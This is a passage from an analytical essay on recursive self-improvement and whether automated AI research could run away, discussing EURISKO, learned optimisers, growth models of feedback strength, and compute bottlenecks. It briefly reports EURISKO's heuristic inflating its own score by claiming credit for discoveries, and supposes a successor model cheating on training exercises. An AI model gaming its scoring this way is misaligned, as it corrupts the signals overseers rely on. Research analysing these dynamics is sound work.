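Lenat therefore switched to storing heuristics and concepts as boxes with many labelled slots. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes the box for an energy gun in a space-war game, where one slot lists the gun as both a defensive and an offensive weapon. When EURISKO changed one slot of a heuristic at a time, the result more often made sense.

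EURISKO's heuristics could now modify other heuristics, including the ones that did the modifying, so its results could feed back into its methods. For example, it derived the advice to investigate cases close to the extremes from the advice to investigate extreme cases. It worked on electronics as well as designing fleets for the game. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that three experiments on three-dimensional microelectronic devices produced some novel designs and design rules.

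EURISKO's changes lasted, altered the program and sometimes helped it to find further changes. Its search space was also less rigid than a tuner's, because it could write rules that nobody had listed in advance. Yudkowsky thinks it still stalled because each improvement led to too few others. A comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, evidently his, compares the program to an investor whose bonds pay so little interest that he can hardly buy any more. Lenat and Brown confirm that discovering new heuristics was hard, but they also report some recent successes, so the judgment that the program stalled is Yudkowsky's rather than theirs.

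Lenat's account suggests a more specific reason for the stall. The decisive improvement was the new way of storing heuristics, which Lenat devised himself. EURISKO could work within it but could not produce another improvement as large.

EURISKO's scoring was another weakness. One of the first heuristics the program created soon had nearly the highest possible score, because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the code from the heuristics. Hall (2007) wrote in *Self-improving AI* that attempts to build a system that would improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century.

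### Optimisers that trained themselves

Luke Metz and colleagues built a loop with much stronger feedback in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021). A **learned optimiser** replaces a hand-written rule such as Adam with a small neural network that takes in the slopes of the loss and outputs changes to the weights.

The small network has its own weights, which also need training. Researchers use it as the optimiser for another network, measure how well that network trains, and calculate how the small network's weights should change. A hand-written optimiser normally then applies those changes.

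Metz and colleagues used the learned optimisers for this step as well. They started with a population of optimisers with random weights and let it train itself, using a form of population-based training to favour the better ones. Progress was slow at first, because an optimiser with random weights hardly trains anything. As the optimisers improved, they trained themselves better, and progress sped up. The skill that fed back was the ability to lower a loss, which is useful for training both other networks and optimisers.

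This loop clearly made the next improvement easier to find, but it could not run away. People had fixed the optimiser's design and the tasks that scored it. For any given design and tasks, some set of weights is the best, and a better optimiser reaches it sooner without being able to go beyond it. A standard equation for growth towards a limit has the same shape:

dq/dt = k × q × (1 − q/Q)

In this equation, q is the quality of the optimiser, Q is the best quality its design allows, and k sets the rate of growth. Growth is nearly exponential while q is small, fastest when q is half of Q, and then slows toward zero as q approaches Q. The equation illustrates how positive feedback and a ceiling can coexist, but it is not fitted to the experiment.

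### Why deep learning changes the picture

The compiler and EURISKO could work on themselves because their abilities were in code that a program can read and edit. Yudkowsky had such systems in mind in 2007 when he wrote of a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the passage in a list of definitions that starts with Good's.

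A language model's ability is mostly in its weights. Nobody wrote them or can point to the ones that make it good or bad at designing experiments. Training code produces weights rather like a compiler's source code produces a program. A model can edit training code as it would any other program, but the edit has no effect until someone trains a new set of weights, which takes a great deal of computation for a leading model. A model could also change its existing weights, but the usual way to find useful changes is to do more training, which means computing the slopes of a loss.

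The usual way to get a better model is therefore to train a successor, which some writers think should not be called recursive self-improvement. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves "true" recursive self-improvement for direct self-modification with fast feedback and **self-transparency**, where the system understands its own workings. Lermen gives the example of a model whose working memory is too small for research. A self-transparent model would edit its memory, while a model that didn't understand its own workings might recognise the problem without knowing how to fix it, in itself or in a successor. A successor could also learn to cheat on training exercises that its less capable predecessor had designed.

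*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* makes a similar distinction. In "easy" recursive self-improvement, AI researchers develop other, better AI. In the "hard" kind, a system changes more than the values of its weights and creates a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals.

A system can improve itself in ways that take fewer resources than training a successor from scratch. It can change its **scaffold**, the code, prompts and tools around the model. Current agents that rewrite their own code do this while the model's weights stay fixed (*Dalek* (2026) describes several). A model can also produce its own training examples. In a method called STaR, which *CARE* (2026) summarises, the model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

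A system can improve greatly through data where there is a reliable score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go with a fixed design. It played against itself, used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and trained the network on the results, so that the next search began from better guesses. The rules of each game determined who had won, but most research questions can't be scored automatically.

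Storing what a system has learned in weights also makes recursion harder to test for. As *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains, an experimenter can easily withhold an improver's notes, prompts or code and measure how much worse it does without them. Knowledge in the weights is harder to withhold, so the experiment needs a different control.

### What should count as recursive self-improvement?

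According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see the beginnings of Good's feedback loop in AI-assisted research, while others see something more mundane. Their disagreement is partly about terminology.

Genewein and colleagues use the term "self-improvement" broadly. They say weak recursive improvement loops, such as neural architecture search and automated hyperparameter tuning, are arguably already at work. They use "self" in a structural sense, to mean only that the process refers back to itself. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord includes both systems that improve their own files and systems that build an entirely new AI.

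*Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, also accepts that weak recursion is common. A technology is weakly recursive if it is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron was for Iron Age smiths. Strong recursion means that a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, and the essay finds no known historical case of it.

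Anthropic uses a strong definition. Favaro and Clark (2026), whom Cunningham quotes, apply the term to an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and described a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

In their September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) count repeated optimisation as self-improvement only if its gains also strengthen the capacity to produce later gains. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but they do not find reliably accelerating self-improvement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites another review that also judged the evidence for compounding improvement to be limited.

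These definitions combine how much people take part with whether the improver gets better, although the two can vary separately. *CARE* describes three degrees of human involvement, in which people review every update, oversee an automatic process, or do not intervene at all. Once started, a random search over learning rates runs without intervention, but it never gets better at searching. In a laboratory where people direct every project, each model might help them build the next one faster. Under a definition based on whether the improver gets better, the laboratory would count as self-improving and the random search would not, while neither would count under Anthropic's definition.

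The sceptic's argument depends more on whether the improver gets better than on whether people are involved. An explosion needs gains that lead to further gains, and human involvement prevents one only if people are what slows the process down. The record of tuning, whatever one calls it, therefore provides little evidence about loops in which the improver gets better.

The word "recursive" caused similar trouble in 2008. In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect most AIs to take off either, but he did expect the outcomes to be extreme. (Their wider argument became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).) In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he argued that a process good at developing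 other processes should either flatline or explode when someone applies it to itself, and that human-scale progress was very unlikely. A system that improved itself steadily for years would count against this view, but a laboratory in which people still do much of the work would be a poor test of it.

The answer to Salvaggio's question about the "self" depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is a single model, a better training recipe is not self-improvement, because the model that found it stays the same. If it is a whole laboratory, with its people and chips, ordinary engineering has been self-improvement for decades. Salvaggio is more concerned with the signal that determines what a loop improves. He argues that something has to generate this signal and something has to be able to change it. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so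 terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain suggests that each new AI might also refine the definition of "better", so that later generations could differ greatly from earlier ones.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy of the activities that people discuss as self-improvement in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. On that evidence, no known system met the strong definitions of self-improvement as of October 2026.

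### Could tuning cross the line by degrees?

The sceptic was right that no sharp line separates choosing a learning rate from writing training code. A tuning program could become recursive through a series of fairly small steps:

1. It chooses settings from ranges that people wrote down.
2. It writes code that adds new options to the search space.
3. It decides which experiments to run and how to interpret them.
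4. A laboratory uses its findings to train the model that will do the next search.
5. That model finds further improvements with less work than its predecessor needed, and the same holds for the model after it.

Choosing experiments and writing code let the program change more, but it could do both for years and improve only other systems. The structure changes when a gain goes to the model that does the searching. This doesn't require a more capable program, since a laboratory could do it by training its next search model with one learning-rate schedule that the program found. The size of the improvement in search then matters most, and it could be anything from nothing to a great deal.

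*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) cites a similar ladder from Duan and colleagues, with five levels that run from executing improvements to improving the improvement process. It places its own learning loop for robots on the lowest three levels and does not claim that the loop reaches the top level. Human involvement can also decline gradually. Cunningham's catalogue of milestones includes "parity", from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which is the point at which removing the AIs would slow a sector down more than removing all the humans.

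Progress from tuning to self-improvement could easily stop at evaluation. A tuner needs only a held-out loss, which a computer can calculate automatically. A system meant to improve its own research ability needs a score for that ability, and the score has to stay reliable as the system gets better at raising it. Genewein and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, which might stall or degenerate without good feedback. EURISKO had a small version of this problem with the heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

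## How strong must the feedback be to run away?

Suppose an outside discovery makes a laboratory's AI 1% better, and each 1% gain causes a further gain of k% in the next round. The gains are then 1%, k%, k²%, k³% and so on. If k is less than 1, they add up to 1/(1 − k)%, which is about 1.11% when k = 0.1 and 2% when k = 0.5. If k is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

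This is the same kind of number as k in the nuclear fission comparison. Feedback can be real without running away. At k = 0.5, every discovery ends up worth twice as much as it would without feedback, but progress still dies out soon after the outside discoveries stop.

The chain leaves out the people who do the research and the fact that ideas get harder to find. A standard model of economic growth includes both.

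### A growth model in which ideas get harder

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

Here S is software efficiency, its growth is a percentage per year, and R is research input. The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra research input helps, and is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as S grows, so that the same research brings less percentage growth.

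The ratio r = a/b is the **returns to research**. If a laboratory doubles its research input and keeps it there, growth speeds up, then slows again as ideas get harder to find. By the time growth is back at its old rate, S has risen by a factor of 2^r, which is 2 if r = 1 and about 2.3 if r = 1.2.

Now let AI do some of the research. Call the human input L, and suppose it grows at a rate n. AI's contribution rises with S, and f is its weight in the total:

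R = L^(1−f) × S^f

Research input then grows at (1 − f)n + f × g, where g is the growth rate of S. For g to stay constant, the growth in research input has to offset the growing difficulty exactly, so a × [(1 − f)n + fg] = bg. Solving for g gives the steady growth rate:

g = a(1 − f)n / (b − af)

The table uses two made-up pairs of values. In one, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so r = 1.2. In the other, a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, so r = 0.8.

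| AI's weight in research, f | Steady growth if r = 1.2 | Steady growth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20n | 0.80n |
| 5% | 1.21n | 0.79n |
| 50% | 1.50n | 0.67n |
| 75% | 3.00n | 0.50n |
| 83% | no steady rate | 0.40n |
| 100% | no steady rate | 0 |

This arithmetic is illustrative, and f is a weight, not a count of tasks. An f of 50% means that a 1% rise in S raises research input by 0.5%. An AI system could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and still have a small f if writing code is not what slows the research.

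With r = 1.2, growth has no steady rate once f reaches b/a, or about 83%. Above that level, the growth rate keeps rising even if human input stays the same. This threshold is the same as in the chain of rounds, where k reaches 1. A 1% gain in S raises research input by f%, which eventually raises S by a further r × f%, so k = r × f. When f is 5%, 50% and 75%, k is 0.06, 0.6 and 0.9.

When r is below 1, k stays below 1 even if AI does all the research. More automation then lowers the steady growth rate, because it replaces a human input that grows at n with software that grows more slowly than n. A laboratory could still get a large one-off boost when it automates, since its research input might jump. The table shows only the growth rate after that boost has worn off.

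The 5% row matters for the sceptic's argument. If r is 1.2, which makes a runaway loop possible, a weight of 5% makes progress only 1% faster than it would be with no AI contribution. Nobody measures algorithmic progress that precisely. Older tuning programs probably had an even lower weight, because most of them didn't get better at tuning when the models they tuned improved. So in this model, we should expect decades of AutoML without an explosion whether r is 1.2 or 0.8. Even at a weight of 50%, growth would be only a quarter faster than with no AI, and most of the speedup comes when the weight is close to the threshold.

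Growth past the threshold need not be sudden either. With full automation and r = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.1, so each doubling of S takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take seven and a half years instead of ten, and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years. In the model that Thorstad took from Bostrom, the first doubling takes 7.5 months and the formula reaches infinity at month 18. Both loops run away, but only the faster one resembles what most people mean by an explosion.

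### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. A runaway loop is possible at their central value but not in the lower part of their range.

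The research organisation Epoch AI had already estimated returns for several kinds of software, including chess programs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, read that work as imperfect evidence, varying from field to field, that r may be above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns of one bias. If some of a field's gains came from software progress elsewhere, the simple model counts them as the work of the field's own researchers and makes a runaway loop look more likely than it is. There may also be a bias in the other direction. AI companies borrow ideas from universities, whose staff and computers have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own. Including the universities' staff and computers would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

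Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a shortcut to estimate r in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. Research effort, measured by staff and experiment compute, also roughly triples, so r is about 1, the threshold for running away.

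The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a factor of 10 a year for all stages of training together, which would make r about 2.1. Another estimate, for pretraining (the long first stage of training), is a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones, which would make r about 0.8 and 0.4. The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because public headcounts include many people who do no research.

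### The strength of the whole loop

In the growth model, f stands for everything that happens between better software and more research. Cunningham and colleagues split f into separately measurable steps. They draw AI development as a diagram of arrows, each with an **elasticity**, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it, so one very weak arrow is enough to make the whole loop weak. For example, a loop of three arrows with elasticities of 2, 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.4.

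What they call the core feedback loop runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability, from capability to research effort, and from research effort back to algorithmic efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if

r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

The last two factors together correspond to f, so this is again the condition k > 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, since even full automation of research is not enough to cause one if the product is below 1.

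They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more compute. One extra point then takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes roughly 15% more research effort if r = 1. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes a laboratory's research at least 15% more productive.

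Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point. Nobody has measured how much more research Anthropic gets done with the newer model, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. A fourfold speed-up over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

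A speed-up of 9% per point corresponds to a loop strength, k, of about 0.56. At that strength, an outside improvement of 1% would eventually grow to about 2.3%. The speed-up over the same 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, argues from the amount of code Anthropic merges that the speed-up of individual researchers is plausibly more than twofold. Labour is also only one part of research, so making people four times faster does not produce four times as much research. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives quite different results:

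| Assumptions | Loop strength, k |
|---|---|
| Research effort up fourfold, r = 1 | 0.56 |
| Research effort up twofold, r = 1 | 0.28 |
| Labour up fourfold, with a weight of one third in research, r = 1 | 0.19 |
| Research effort up fourfold, r = 2.1 | 1.18 |

The last row is above the threshold, but it is not the most likely case, because it pairs the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a speed-up that is probably too high. Still, the conclusion that the loops are too weak depends on the value of r, which nobody knows to within a factor of two.

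An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, each brought a gain of more than 15%, and the loop was already at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to rise, and they compare this to how going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also suggest a way to estimate the effect without asking staff how much faster they feel. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a number for how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of the old one. A 2023 study implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would reach the threshold only if it spent about half its research budget on running models. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short. No laboratory publishes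 this share of spending, but it is changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note about the paper, call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They regard the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is therefore weak evidence against a runaway loop in 2026, and is more useful for showing which measurements would change the answer.

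### Narrow gains and short spurts

AI could also get much better at the skills that feed back into AI research without getting much better at anything else, which a single index of capability would not show. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that help to improve algorithms **narrow** capabilities, and those that matter for the wider economy **broad** ones. Only the narrow ones are part of the core loop. If they feed back strongly enough, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate with little effect on medicine or law.

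They think this is plausible because a computer can easily check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI can practise such tasks by itself. Broad skills may need data that is hard to collect. They also describe how a narrow acceleration could spread, for example if a system optimising only for benchmark scores found an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

The loop may also improve only some kinds of algorithm. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times more efficient reduces the total to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however strong the feedback was at the start. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" like this, because AI will probably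 help with some parts of training much more than others. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Automated tuning levelled off in a similar way. So a burst of faster progress at one laboratory would not be enough to show that a long acceleration had begun.

### A reproduction number for AI research

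Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. The outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R_AI = χ × (recursive gain) / (hardening rate)

The recursive gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that potential gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. The hardening rate is how much less productive research becomes as the easy ideas run out.

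Suppose a 1% improvement could make later research 0.8% more productive, while harder ideas make it 0.5% less productive. If half of the potential gain is realized, R_AI is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the effect fades from one generation to the next. If three-quarters is realized, R_AI is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the effect grows. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so a laboratory could raise R_AI above 1 just by getting better at checking and using what its AI produces.

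In the growth model above, the recursive gain is af and the hardening rate is b. If nothing is lost on the way, R_AI is af/b, which is again k. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related threshold. Both start from similar assumptions about research, so their agreement is little evidence that those assumptions are true.

In Burtsev's treatment, which also accounts for time, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R_AI, because they speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that a loop is running away. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also be indistinguishable from ordinary progress at first.

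Each improvement can feed back only through the next system, which limits how fast even a strong loop can grow. When research is very fast, an extra gain multiplies by about R_AI in each development cycle. With R_AI = 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows by 44% a year. Faster research cannot push growth beyond that rate unless the cycle also gets shorter.

A runaway phase can also end. In Burtsev's example, capability x is 0 today and can reach at most 1 with the current way of building AI, and the hardening rate is 2/(1 − x). If the realised gain stayed at 5, R_AI would start at 2.5, fall to 1 at x = 0.6, and reach 0.5 at x = 0.8. These values are illustrative and can't be used to predict dates. A new approach to building AI could raise the limit and restart the process.

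Finally, laboratories learn from one another. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also picks up gains from the other with a strength of 0.4, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Measurements inside one company could therefore show a fading loop even when the loop across the whole industry is growing.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

The calculations so far treat research as a single input, but researchers both think of ideas and test them. The tests use **experiment compute**, the computing power used to try out ideas rather than for the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. AI can supply far more thinking without adding chips. If progress needs both, a surge of AI researchers would end up waiting for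 experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, takes this to be the best objection to a runaway loop in software. He states it with a formula that economists use for combining labour and machines:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is thinking, whether by people or AI. The number ρ describes how well compute and thinking can replace each other. Economists often report the **elasticity of substitution** instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Extra thinking can make up for missing compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, any given amount of compute limits how fast progress can go. The table shows how much faster progress becomes with more thinking and the same compute.

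| ρ | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 times faster | 32 times | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch researchers whom Davidson quotes cite a study that put σ at 0.7 for American manufacturing. They argue that at that value, a software explosion would die out before efficiency had risen tenfold. They also say that no good estimate of σ exists for AI research.

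Whitfill and Wu tried to supply one. They first work out what each case would mean once AI can fully replace human researchers, with compute held fixed. If σ is above 1, explosive growth still requires r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training leading models. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3, close to the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

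They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. From 27 yearly observations, they got σ = 2.58, which would leave a runaway loop possible.

But leading models also grew, so a near-frontier experiment, meaning one close to the size of the largest models, needed more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and the companies had kept paying for them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,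 extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The two results point in opposite directions, and the data cannot show which is right. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The wages and headcounts are also partly guesswork. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham, they describe the findings as inconclusive.

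Davidson replies that figures from manufacturing measure what happens when a factory adds workers, while AI researchers might also become smarter and think faster. He adds that most of those figures come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways of working that suit whatever they have most of, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. He also finds the ceilings in the table implausibly low. Unlimited numbers of superb researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software, and he doubts that the resulting speedup would be less than tenfold.

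Davidson's most direct reply is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency gains don't increase their number. Davidson responds that this number has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

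That response assumes progress would have continued without ever larger training runs, and there is some evidence against this. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that past algorithmic progress mostly benefited large models. In an extreme version of this finding, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would then soon run out of useful discoveries. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected large models, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

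Compute can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the core loop, so the total can exceed 1 even when software alone does not. They expect the economic loops to be slower because they depend on building chips and power stations.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would limit progress only late in a software explosion. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is a personal judgment, and he says further research could change it.

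Much of the disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they predict it well, AI researchers can learn a lot with few chips. In the tuning studies, learning rates often carried over to wider networks, but the new optimisers lost most of their advantage on larger models. A laboratory that had tested those optimisers only on small models would have made a good choice but greatly overestimated how much it would help large ones.

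## What does the steady record of machine learning progress prove?

People did nearly all of the research that improved machine learning between about 2012, when deep networks came to dominate image recognition, and 2024. Programs tuned settings and, towards the end, helped to write code, but people chose the problems, designed the networks and judged the results. Models improved quickly throughout. Sceptics take this record as evidence that progress in AI does not run away. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how well researchers have measured the progress.

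### How fast efficiency improved

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used over 200 language model results on the Penn Treebank and Wikitext from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same performance. The compute needed halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months would cut the compute 380-fold, while halving every 5 months would cut it nearly 17 million-fold. Growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

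In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such results depend heavily on the performance target. Early designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later designs look only slightly better. But early designs might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a later estimate of algorithmic progress in vision, about 2.5 times a year, with an 80% interval from 1.8 to 6.

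For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar halving times. Ho and colleagues measured 8 months, a study of falling prices measured 7½ months, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed 6 months.

Estimates of a different quantity are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an ability falls once some model has it. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines, with individual lines ranging from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an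 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that a few wastefully trained models had produced the result. When the author excluded the two most suspect models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median did not change. A harder objection to answer is that later models have probably had more training aimed at the benchmarks, which would make them look more efficient than they are. Catching up is also easier than reaching a level of performance first, because a small model can learn from the output of a large one. A high catch-up rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the leading models would improve on a fixed number of chips.

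According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, almost all the evidence points to gains of several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Progress has certainly been fast, but it is less certain that it has been steady, because most of the estimation methods fit a constant rate to noisy data. Progress could have sped up moderately during the decade without anyone being able to tell.

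### A few large changes and many small ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same held-out loss. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Removing any one of them usually raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

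The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a full modern transformer with an LSTM, the actual gain was 7.9-fold. This is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the difference disappears if some inventions help more as training gets larger. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, none with more than 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers then extended both trends to a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. The gains in the table below multiply together, so the last column gives each gain's share of the logarithm of the total.

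| Change | Gain at a 2023 budget | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, still 6.5 times short of the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

This matters for the version of the objection that rests on automated tuning, because most of the changes that a tuner could have found are in the bottom row. The middle row is an exception, since it amounts to choosing two numbers well. The split implied by an influential 2020 scaling law put too much of a laboratory's compute into bigger models and too little into data. Later work traced the mistake partly to small experiments and to a warm-up period that stayed the same length at every size. It was a tuning error, and correcting it helped more at large compute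 budgets than at small ones. But the transformer, in the top row, lay outside every tuner's search space.

A smooth exponential rise in measured efficiency could come largely from smooth growth in spending, even if inventions are rare. Gundlach and colleagues work out an example in which laboratories keep training the same kind of transformer on budgets that grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

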